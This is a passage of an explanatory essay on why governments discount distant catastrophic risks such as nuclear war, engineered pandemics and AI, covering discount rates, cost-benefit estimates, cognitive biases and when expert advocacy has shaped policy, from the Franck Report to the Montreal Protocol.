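# Why governments discount distant catastrophic technology risks, and when expert advocacy changes policy

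## What counts as a distant catastrophic risk, and what counts as influence

Since the 1940s scientists have repeatedly warned governments that a new technology could do grave harm worldwide, and governments have acted on only some of these warnings. In 1987, for example, they adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting the manufactured chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Countries have since phased out 99 per cent of those chemicals, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. Decades earlier, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the wartime bomb project asked the US government to seek international control of nuclear weapons to prevent an arms race (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). Talks on control failed in 1946, and the United States and the Soviet Union went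 on to build large arsenals.

Better evidence, better advocates, an easier problem and milder rivalry between states would each explain the difference, and two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Doing so also requires clear terms, because people use "catastrophic", "discounting" and "influence" to mean several things.

### Catastrophic and existential risks

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do severe harm to people across the world. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the second term its usual academic meaning, sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by scope (how many people they reach) and intensity (how badly they hurt each one), with probability as a separate dimension. He classed a worldwide harm from which humanity could recover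 as "endurable" and gave the thinning of the ozone layer as his example. On his account, an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been existential, but a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be, however many people it killed. The ozone treaty is therefore stronger evidence about how governments treat a serious global danger than about how they treat a threat of extinction.

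The US Congress defined "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (text in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*), limiting it to outcomes that would end in human extinction. Under the Act, global catastrophic risk covers events that would significantly harm civilisation, or set it back, at the global scale. A permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore be an existential risk under Bostrom's definition but only a global catastrophic risk under the Act.

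This reflects a disagreement about values, because judging whether humanity has lost its potential requires deciding what humanity ought to become. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's later work ties the answer to technological maturity. A billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress would then count as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction in a nuclear war. They would rather study extinction separately from the ethics of what makes a future good. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, addresses the more technical question of whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value (the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, then summed). A large nuclear war or a severe engineered pandemic would be catastrophic on any of these definitions.

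"Distant" also has two meanings. A harm may be distant in time, so that it will probably occur after the people now in office have left. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND prepared the first assessment under the 2022 act, for which Congress had set a horizon of thirty years, or more than seven presidential terms. A harm may also be distant from experience. A nuclear war could start tomorrow, but no serving official has ever managed one.

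### Who the decision-makers are

The government decision-makers whom scientists try to warn include national leaders, legislators, civil servants and military planners, who answer to different people. The 2022 act, for example, puts the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency in charge of assessing global catastrophic risk, and requires them to coordinate with sixteen further sets of officials. These include the president's national security adviser, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials from the Treasury, the space agency and the Geological Survey. The report on the assessment then goes to four congressional committees.

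Congress wanted the report by December 2023. The department published it about ten months late, around the beginning of November 2024 (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The delay proves little by itself, since reports to Congress are often late. But a danger that sixteen offices share may be nobody's main job, and even an official who is fully persuaded of the danger may lack the money or authority to act.

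### Three meanings of "discounting"

Critics say that governments "discount" the future, and they may have any of three things in mind.

One kind of discounting is deliberate. Economists apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce a future cost or benefit to compare it with one today. At 3 per cent a year, a loss of $100 billion fifty years from now counts as about $23 billion. The right rate is disputed, but if a treasury chooses one openly, others can examine and challenge its choice.

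Another is a judgement that the event is unlikely. An official who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million will spend less on guarding against it than a colleague who puts it at one in a hundred, and may be right to. Such estimates should be judged by the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts it as a genuine risk at the time because people must act on the best estimate they have. By the same reasoning, an official who dismissed a danger on good evidence and was then unlucky should not be faulted.

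Neglect means giving a danger less weight than the decision-maker's own stated values and the evidence would justify. Suppose a health minister says that people alive in 2080 matter as much as people alive now, and accepts that a terrible pandemic has a one-in-fifty chance of happening by then. The minister knows of a cheap measure that would halve the chance, but drops it from the budget because no voter will ask about it. This is a mistake by the minister's own standards, and we can see that without settling the ethics of future generations. Only neglect is clearly an error, because showing that a discount rate is too high requires first winning an argument about ethics and economic growth, and showing that a probability estimate is too low requires winning one about evidence.

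This definition is hard to apply because it is so strict. A small budget for pandemic defence could reflect neglect, a high discount rate, a low estimate of the danger, or a belief that more money would achieve nothing. In 2002, Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic work existed on existential risk, and offered three partial explanations: the technologies were new, the subject was speculative and crossed many disciplines, and people dislike thinking about depressing things. Only the last is clearly neglect, since the other two may be ordinary ignorance or reasonable caution.

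Under this definition, anyone who openly cares nothing for the future is also not guilty of neglecting it, which limits what advocates can claim. Some arguments for prioritizing extinction above every other concern depend on the value of the enormous number of people who might live later. Cremer and Kemp think that few people share the ethical theory behind those arguments. In one survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories to which it belongs. A government that declines to count trillions of hypothetical lives may be mistaken, but it is not neglecting anything by its own standards. The charge of neglect is stronger when it concerns people the government already says it protects.

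### Advice, advocacy and epistemic communities

Expert advice informs a decision, while expert advocacy is an effort by people with technical knowledge to win a particular policy. A virologist who tells a minister how easily a modified virus might spread is giving advice, but becomes an advocate by pressing the minister to ban the experiment. Christensen (2020), in *Expert knowledge and policymaking*, reviews a finer scheme of four roles that Roger Pielke Jr. proposed in 2007. A pure scientist leaves the use of findings to others, a science arbiter answers factual questions, an issue advocate argues for one option, and an honest broker lays out the range of options. Christensen adds that scholars rarely explain how to tell these roles apart in practice.

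Experts move between giving neutral advice and advocating a policy. Franck and colleagues wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but then urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before considering its use against Japan. The distinction still matters for judging success, because if an adviser has no preferred policy, there is no outcome against which to measure their influence.

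Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, gave political scientists the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals whose claim to knowledge in their field carries authority. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for valid knowledge, and a policy aim. In Haas's account, their power begins when officials do not understand a problem well enough to tell where their country's interest lies, and so turn to people who can explain it. If those people then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views can outlast the crisis that brought them in.

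The concept is harder to apply than to state. Christensen complains that researchers seldom have the detailed evidence on beliefs that it requires, and that they have applied the label to many groups without checking. Authority especially needs checking. The Chicago scientists had shared beliefs and a policy aim, but military censors inked out sentences of their report, which suggests that officials did not treat them as an authority on policy.

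A focusing event is a sudden, widely seen event that moves a known problem up the political agenda when experts cannot. After the bombing of Hiroshima, for example, scientists who had been writing secret memoranda in June 1945 were addressing the readers of *Life* magazine by October, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. People have learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, as Bostrom points out, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Advocates concerned with existential risks therefore have to rely on smaller disasters and near misses, which may resemble the feared event only loosely.

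### From warning to action

A warning must pass four stages before a government acts on it. Someone with power must notice it and then believe it. Acting must be worth the trouble for the person in office, who has a career, a budget and opponents to consider. The action must also be compatible with what rival states will do.

Proposals for atomic control failed at different stages. In 1945, the Chicago scientists' report failed at the first stage because, according to the Nuclear Museum, neither President Truman nor Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. A year later, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Truman administration itself proposed an international atomic authority to the United Nations. The obstacle by then was US-Soviet rivalry, which more eloquent scientists would not have changed. American officials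 feared Soviet troops in Europe and would not give up the bomb without adequate controls, while Soviet officials would not give up their veto and were racing to build their own bomb. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

Inaction is the normal outcome, as a rough calculation illustrates. If a warning had an even chance of passing each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, one warning in sixteen would lead to action. If officials were certain to notice the warning, that would rise only to one in eight. In reality the stages affect one another. For example, a leader who expects a rival to cheat has less to gain from acting, and may also be less willing to believe the warning.

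### How far a policy has moved

It helps to grade official responses in four steps, because advocates tend to count any response as a success. First, officials spend time on the issue. Second, a government or international body makes an official statement. Third, a legislature or treaty creates a binding rule. Fourth, behaviour changes, as when factories stop making a chemical or armies dismantle a weapon.

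Ozone policy slowly reached all four levels, while atomic control got no further than official statements. IISD's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025) gives the dates for ozone. A UN conference adopted a plan of action in 1977. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to cooperate on monitoring and research but did not require them to cut anything. Countries agreed to binding limits in 1987, the limits took effect in 1989, and production of ozone-depleting chemicals then fell.

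A policy's place on the scale depends on which outcome we are judging. The 2022 act is a binding law that requires an assessment every ten years, but as a measure against pandemics or nuclear war it belongs on the bottom step. Steps can also happen out of order, as when an industry changes its practice before any law requires it.

### Did the experts cause it?

Christensen defines influence as the ability to shape a decision in line with one's preferences, and sets out three ways to look for it. Researchers can trace the process, following what the experts wanted, whether they got access, what they argued, how officials responded and what the final decision contained. They can ask participants who was influential, though people overstate their own influence and few have first-hand knowledge of any one decision. Or they can compare what experts asked for with what they got. This last method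 is the easiest to apply to many cases, but its results are also the easiest to misread, since a match may reflect the work of someone else who wanted the same thing.

Whatever the method, three questions need an answer in every case.

To estimate what would have happened without the experts, Haas and his fellow contributors compared policymakers in one country over time, and compared countries where expert communities were active with countries where they were not. The comparison between countries helps, but those with active experts may also be richer or have different voters.

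*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists proposals for international control of atomic energy, starting with the physicist Niels Bohr's in July 1944. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research from inside the government, proposed it in a memorandum that September, nine months before the Chicago report. When the US government took up international control after the war, it was following its own officials at least as much as the scientists in Chicago.

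For ozone, measurements help show whether the change lasted. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), found that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the weakest in over two decades, with a peak ozone shortfall more than 25 per cent smaller than the 1990 to 2010 average. One mild year is weak evidence, because the hole varies a good deal with the weather. A better sign is that countries have kept to the treaty for more than three decades. If they continue to comply, UNEP expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

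### Why the famous cases mislead

The well-known cases are a biased sample. People remember warnings that came true and campaigns that won, but forget false alarms and sound warnings that were ignored. A warning that officials heeded in time can later look like a false alarm because nothing happened. Experts who took part often write the history, and they have reason to give themselves a large role in successes and to blame failures on politicians who didn't listen. Existential risks distort the sample further, because nobody would be left to study a case in which prevention failed completely.

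Scholars' choice of cases adds to the problem. The volume that Haas introduced examined seven expert groups, in fields such as whaling, banking and arms control. The contributors compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, but every issue they chose had such a group at work somewhere. The volume therefore could not show how often governments settle an issue on which no expert group has formed. However, one contributor, G. John Ikenberry, found that experts on the post-war economy could agree only on matters that were not politically contested.

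Well-chosen cases can still show how experts influence policy, but not how often they do. To estimate that, Christensen suggests coding a large number of reports from expert advisory bodies for how closely later decisions matched their recommendations. This would be laborious, because someone would have to find the relevant decision for each report or establish that none followed. It would be most practical in countries where the government has to reply to its advisers.

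## How economic discounting treats rare and distant catastrophes

Deliberate discounting, the kind economists do with an openly chosen rate, rests on a short formula. If a loss of size B will happen in t years, and r is the yearly discount rate, its value today is

B / (1 + r)^t

Economists call the discounted value of a future cost its present value. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gives a small example. At a 7 per cent discount rate, an ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million in 2024 terms if it begins in 2025, and as $163 million if it begins in 2027.

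Discounting matters little over a few years but a great deal over a century. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth about $52 billion today at a discount rate of 3 per cent and about $1.2 billion at 7 per cent. A government using the higher rate should refuse to pay $2 billion now, even if the payment were certain to avert the loss.

### Where the rate comes from

Many economists derive the rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

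r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the amount by which we mark down a benefit merely because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. Aversion to inequality, η (eta), is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the person receiving it gets richer. If η is 1, a dollar counts half as much for someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it counts a quarter as much. With δ at 1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 2 per cent, the discount rate is 3 per cent. Raising η to 2 makes it 5 per cent.

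The growth term rests on a forecast that our descendants will probably be richer than we are, which makes it seem unfair to ask much of us on their behalf. A large enough catastrophe would make that forecast false. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year after a nuclear war, then with δ at 1 per cent and η at 2 the discount rate would be minus 1 per cent, and a dollar for the survivors would count for more than a dollar today. The ordinary rate assumes that growth continues, so an analyst who applies it to such a war leaves out part of the harm.

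Applying the rate to lives is even harder to defend. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, pointed out in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that a 5 per cent rate would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all eight billion people now alive. The argument that richer descendants may benefit less from an extra dollar doesn't apply to staying alive, which is worth no less to them. Officials who discount lives anyway usually appeal to opportunity cost, since money spent on saving lives later could have earned a return, or saved other lives, in the meantime.

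The choice of rate is also political. In 2023 the White House budget office issued new guidance with a 2 per cent rate, at which the trillion-dollar loss a century away would be worth about $138 billion today. The office withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the older guidance, agencies calculate at both 3 and 7 per cent. The reversal followed an executive order on deregulation, as the environmental data group EDGI explains in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

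### How a small yearly risk adds up

Unlike the trillion-dollar loss, a nuclear war has no fixed date. If each year carries an independent chance p of war, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A risk of 1 per cent a year comes to about 4 per cent over a four-year presidential term and 63 per cent over a century. Twenty-five successive one-term presidents could each correctly believe that war is unlikely before the next election, even though war at some point in their hundred years is more likely than not.

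The political scientist Matthew Rendall applies this arithmetic to nuclear deterrence in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022). He argues that the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, and that any risk that persists will eventually produce the event. He compares deterrence to air travel. A safe landing depends heavily on the pilot's skill and partly on luck, and an airline that flies for long enough will have a crash however good its pilots are. Deterrence can therefore look safe in any one decade and still be bound to fail eventually.

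Rendall calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term he adapts from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. The nuclear states benefit now, in status and in what many people believe is a lower risk of conventional war, while the harm from a nuclear war may come long after today's leaders and voters are dead. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the average wait is a hundred years. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, which combined several kinds of estimate, puts the risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38 per cent a year, which makes the average wait more than 260 years. Each generation may gain more than it expects to lose by keeping the weapons, right up to the generation that has the war. If so, governments are acting on a real conflict of interest between generations.

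Survey evidence does not fit this account well. Rendall reports that Americans in 2018 put the chance of a nuclear attack affecting them in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent, and people who believe that can hardly think the harm would fall on someone else. He responds that few people make the gamble consciously, and that they see nuclear war as a real danger but not an immediate one.

A danger of this kind still matters at a high discount rate. Suppose a war would cost $1 trillion and the risk stays at 1 per cent a year. The present value of the expected loss is the full cost multiplied by p/(p + r), where p is the yearly risk and r is the discount rate. That is $250 billion at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $125 billion at 7 per cent. A loss of the same size certain to occur in exactly a hundred years is worth only $1.2 billion today at 7 per cent. The average wait for the war is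 also a hundred years, but the expected loss is worth more today because the war might come as early as next year.

### Whether the yearly risk stays constant

Rendall's conclusion does not hold if the annual risk falls fast enough, because a risk can stay above zero forever without making the event inevitable. Nye (2022), in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, quotes an example from Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth each year, the chance that nuclear war ever happens is 5 per cent.

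Garwin's path requires a steep decline, though, to a yearly risk of about one in 9,000 after twenty years. If the risk fell by 1 per cent of its value each year, the chance of an eventual war would still be about 63 per cent, the same as over a century at constant risk. Nobody has shown that the risk is falling at either rate.

The risk also varies from year to year. Nye notes in his essay, also published in The Strategist as *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 per cent. A constant yearly figure averages a few very dangerous weeks with many quiet years. Events in one year also affect the risk in the next, since a frightening but limited accident may lead governments to take more care.

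The historical record is not enough to determine the annual risk of nuclear war. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of eighty years without nuclear war would have been under 2 per cent, so a figure that high looks implausible. At 1 per cent a year the chance would have been 45 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it would have been 92 per cent, so the record is consistent with either rate.

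Rendall makes his claim conditional on no major change. He allows that new technology might make nuclear weapons irrelevant, or that Western Europe's kind of stable peace might spread. It is therefore too strong to say that deterrence must fail, but it is hard to dispute that it will fail unless something reduces the risk quickly. Expecting such a reduction also weakens his claim about who would bear the harm, because on Garwin's path about nine-tenths of all the remaining risk falls within the next ten years, and therefore on people alive today.

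### Counting only people alive now

If much of the danger falls on people alive today, a government should not need to decide what it owes future generations before it acts. Shulman and Thornley try to show this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the methods US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They argue that appeals to the value of future lives would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that a democratic government that demanded those sacrifices would lose its voters' support.

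They define a global catastrophe narrowly, as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take its probability mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risks over the next hundred years at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is 17 per cent over the century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

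They next propose a ten-year prevention programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear risk reduction and AI safety research. They add up published budgets to get about $320 billion, and allow $400 billion to be cautious. For comparison, the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

Shulman and Thornley value the benefit using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, with a range starting at about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest figure and assume that the programme cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1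 percentage points over the decade. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount the whole benefit for ten years at 7 per cent, as if it all came at the end of the decade, which gives $646 billion. About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if only their benefits are counted.

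The verdict depends most on the 0.1 percentage points, as changing one input at a time makes clear.

| Assumption | Benefit, against a cost of $400 billion |
|---|---|
| Starting case: 0.1-point cut in risk, $7 million a life, 7 per cent rate | $646 billion |
| Discount rate of 3 per cent | $945 billion |
| $11.8 million a life | $1.09 trillion |
| 0.5-point cut in risk | $3.2 trillion |
| 0.01-point cut in risk | $65 billion |

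The programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 0.08 if only people alive now count. Shulman and Thornley do not derive their 0.1-point figure. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours, and they judge it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is 0.5 points. The 17 per cent figure is not used in the multiplication, so it matters less than it seems to. It only makes a 0.1-point cut look modest, at about a twentieth of the risk in a decade. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same cut.

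In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a similar result for AI alone, with the same weakness. His rule of thumb multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of a life. If 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level, the risk is 1 per cent, and an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the product is 1.8 per cent, roughly the share of national income worth spending each year. In his full model, which gives no weight to future generations, the best share averages 8.1 per cent across ten million simulations. But in a third of the simulations the best amount is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

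So a finance minister who doubts that the programme would work can refuse to fund it without appealing to a high discount rate. On present evidence, that doubt is the more defensible objection.

### Whether fear of extinction makes people impatient

Both calculations assume that a larger danger is a stronger reason to act. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that a larger danger can instead weaken the reason to act. In their model, death is the only reason for discounting. Each year, a person dies individually with probability m, and humanity dies out with probability M. A selfish person values next year's consumption at (1 − M)(1 − m) times this year's and does not care whether they die alone or with everyone else.

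If people value their descendants' consumption as their own and births replace deaths, they do not discount the future for their own mortality, so m drops out of the formula and leaves 1 − M. They still discount for extinction, because it leaves no heirs. Someone who believes that M is 0.1 per cent a year counts a benefit fifty years away at 95 per cent of its value. If they come to believe M is 1 per cent, they count it at only 61 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that warnings about extinction may make people less willing to invest in preventing it, which leaves the risk high.

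The first half of this is sound, but the second half does not follow from the model, because nobody in it chooses how much to spend on prevention. When Jones adds that choice, a higher risk justifies more spending. His baseline risk of 1 per cent justifies spending 15.8 per cent of national income a year, and a risk of 2 per cent justifies 23.2 per cent. Growiec and Prettner's own earlier work also supports heavy spending on prevention. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they find that a planner with a 3 per cent discount rate, facing an AI extinction risk of about 1 per cent, would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove it.

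The results are consistent once we consider what the money buys. Believing that the world may end soon is a good reason to neglect a forest that matures in eighty years, but a poor reason to neglect the thing that might end the world, unless we also believe that nothing can be done about it. Growiec and Prettner allow for this exception, since people who expect a measure to work would approve it and lower their estimate of the risk. In theory, then, advocates' warnings could backfire if they come without a credible remedy, but Growiec and Prettner do not test this prediction on anyone's behaviour.

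### The objection that the probabilities are invented

Every number so far for the chance of a nuclear war or an AI disaster is somebody's judgement. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, call such figures a pretence of rigour that "masks our ignorance and uncertainty about the future". They argue that we know how often coins land heads because people have tossed many coins, whereas a poll of AI researchers about an unprecedented event only collects opinions. They also suspect that calculation favours dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains over slower ones such as the erosion of democracy.

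Much evidence supports the complaint that estimates of catastrophic risk are unreliable. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* reports that published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war differ widely. They also change with the news. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* says commentators' estimates "mushroomed" after Russia retaliated for the 2022 attack on the Kerch Bridge. Shulman and Thornley themselves concede that AI researchers' answers in one survey shifted implausibly with small changes in the wording of the question.

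The usual reply is that decisions often need much less precision than the critics suppose. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has applied the methods of reactor safety to deterrence, argues that an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten or even a hundred can be useful. If the chance of deterrence failing were one in 100 million a year, about the rate of extinction-level asteroid strikes, the risk would be tolerable. If it were 1 per cent a year, a child born today would probably see a nuclear war. Those figures differ by a factor of a million, so even a very rough estimate is enough to distinguish them. Leigh adds that without cost-benefit analysis, governments would have no disciplined way to think about the size of the loss. Officials who decline to state a probability still assume one implicitly when they set a budget.

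This reply is more convincing about the size of the danger than about the effect of spending. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the spending would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the true reduction were a tenth of that, the spending would be a clear waste rather than a clear bargain, and if it were ten times as large, the bargain would be overwhelming. The critics are right about this estimate, and the "$646 billion" benefit deserves little trust as a precise figure.

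Part of the programme survives this objection. Pandemics about as bad as Covid-19 have come roughly once a century, so their probability can be estimated from past frequency. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley's measures against pandemics would cost. How far those measures would cut the risk is still a matter of judgement, but there is at least a past event to base it on. For nuclear war, better forecasting could help a little. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues for estimating the probability of specified events on the way to escalation. We will be able to check some of those forecasts soon enough to learn which forecasters to trust.

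### What discount rates can explain

A 7 per cent discount rate, applied consistently, fully explains why a government would ignore a harm a century away, but no official rate makes a large loss within thirty years negligible. A $1 trillion loss in ten years is worth $744 billion today at 3 per cent and $508 billion at 7 per cent. For a loss in thirty years, the horizon Congress chose for its assessment of global catastrophic risk, the figures are $412 billion and $131 billion. Jones, using a rate of about 1 per cent, also finds that delay lowers the best yearly spending on reducing AI risk but leaves it large. Moving the danger from five years away to twenty lowers that spending from 16.9 to 10.2 per cent of national income, partly because there are more years in which to spend.

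Private impatience could lead officials to neglect distant catastrophes. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average, though the estimates vary enormously. At that rate, a $1 trillion loss ten years away is valued at $58 billion today. An official who publishes a rate of 3 per cent but decides as if it were 33 per cent is neglecting the future in the strict sense.

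## How people in office judge rare and distant dangers

Private impatience may be one reason officials neglect distant disasters. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) offers another, which is that some catastrophes are so rare that nobody gets the chance to learn how to prevent them. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which users of a shared pasture each graze a few animals too many and together ruin it. People can learn to prevent that because they see the grass getting thinner.

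Wiener, a law professor who once worked on environmental policy in the White House, gives three reasons why catastrophic risks are neglected. Dangers that people have never experienced do not come to mind, very large death tolls numb their feelings, and penalties cannot deter someone who would not survive to face them. Only the first two are errors of judgement. Better information would not change the third, because people who ignore a penalty they will never face are not making a mistake.

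### Dangers that nobody remembers

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Availability* (1973) by having people listen to lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other listeners tried to write down the names and recalled, on average, 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

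Wiener's "unavailability heuristic" is the same habit applied to things that have never happened. If no example comes to mind, the danger seems remote, even when the evidence for it is good. This fits an engineered pandemic better than nuclear war, for which Hiroshima is a vivid example. Americans who put their chance of living through a nuclear attack at close to 50 per cent could picture such an attack.

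Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people also overreact to unlikely risks that stir strong emotion. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman argues that people struggle to keep in mind that something is both terrible and unlikely, so they focus on one and ignore the other. He thinks they tend to overreact if the danger already upsets them and to dismiss it if it does not.

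### Learning the odds from experience

Officials can learn about a risk from a briefing paper or from living through years in which nothing happens. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether the way people learn about a risk affects their choices. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and pressed them as often as they liked to see what each paid, then chose one to play for real.

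One of the six problems resembles a decision about insurance. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64 per cent of those who read the odds and 28 per cent of those who had pressed the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience makes people give rare events too little weight.

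Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times before deciding, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. Critics replied that these students had weighed their evidence properly but had too little of it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that small samples are not the whole explanation. Briefing officials on the true odds should make up for a small sample, but the effect of a briefing can wear off. When people read that they can lose 1 point for certain or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they at first prefer the certain loss. After fewer than five rounds of playing and seeing the results, they switch to the gamble.

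Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20 per cent or less as rare, so the students they tested faced nothing as improbable as a catastrophe. The sampling problem is worse for rarer events. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, an official with a twenty-year career has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it. The experience of such an official, and of most of their colleagues, will suggest that the danger is imaginary.

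Wiener argues for precaution because nobody can learn from these dangers, rather than because the science is uncertain. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe may increase the risk of another, so governments still need to analyze these dangers carefully before acting.

### Death tolls too large to feel

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues measured numbing in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). They asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives when a disease put 15,000 people at risk, and 100,000 when it put 290,000 at risk. Respondents were in effect willing to pay about $1,100 to save a life from the less widespread disease and $100 to save one from the more widespread disease.

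They seem to have judged a programme partly by the share of the problem it would solve. That habit works against measures that slightly reduce an enormous risk. Shulman and Thornley expected their programme to save 181,500 American lives by cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That number sounds small beside a disaster that would kill five billion people, but it would sound impressive for a cure for a disease that kills 200,000.

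The size of a possible disaster can also increase concern. Sandman compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 in the next decade. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he says people will probably accept the scattered deaths and certainly not the threat to the neighbourhood. He thinks this reaction changes at the extreme, because a pandemic that would kill billions is so far beyond anything people have seen that they round its probability down to zero.

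Sandman adds that some people who seem indifferent are frightened and in denial, or believe that nothing can be done. Giving them a more alarming figure would then make matters worse. His argument draws on long practice in risk communication rather than a controlled test, but it supports the earlier suspicion that warnings without a credible remedy can backfire.

### Penalties that nobody survives to pay

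Governments usually discourage dangerous behaviour by punishing people afterwards. This fails for catastrophes. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $100 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Compulsory insurance would not solve the problem, because no insurer could pay $1 trillion either.

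The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy for AI companies in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. When an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind that could have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay for that risk while it was still in business. Weil concedes that this would work poorly if small accidents do not come before large ones. It would also require changing the current law of punitive damages, which he considers poorly suited to this purpose.

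National leaders are in a similar position to the company, since a president whose policy ends in nuclear war is unlikely to face the voters again. The risk to their own lives is some deterrent, but a leader's fear of dying reflects the value of one life, or of one family, and the war might kill billions.

### Whether legislators judge any better

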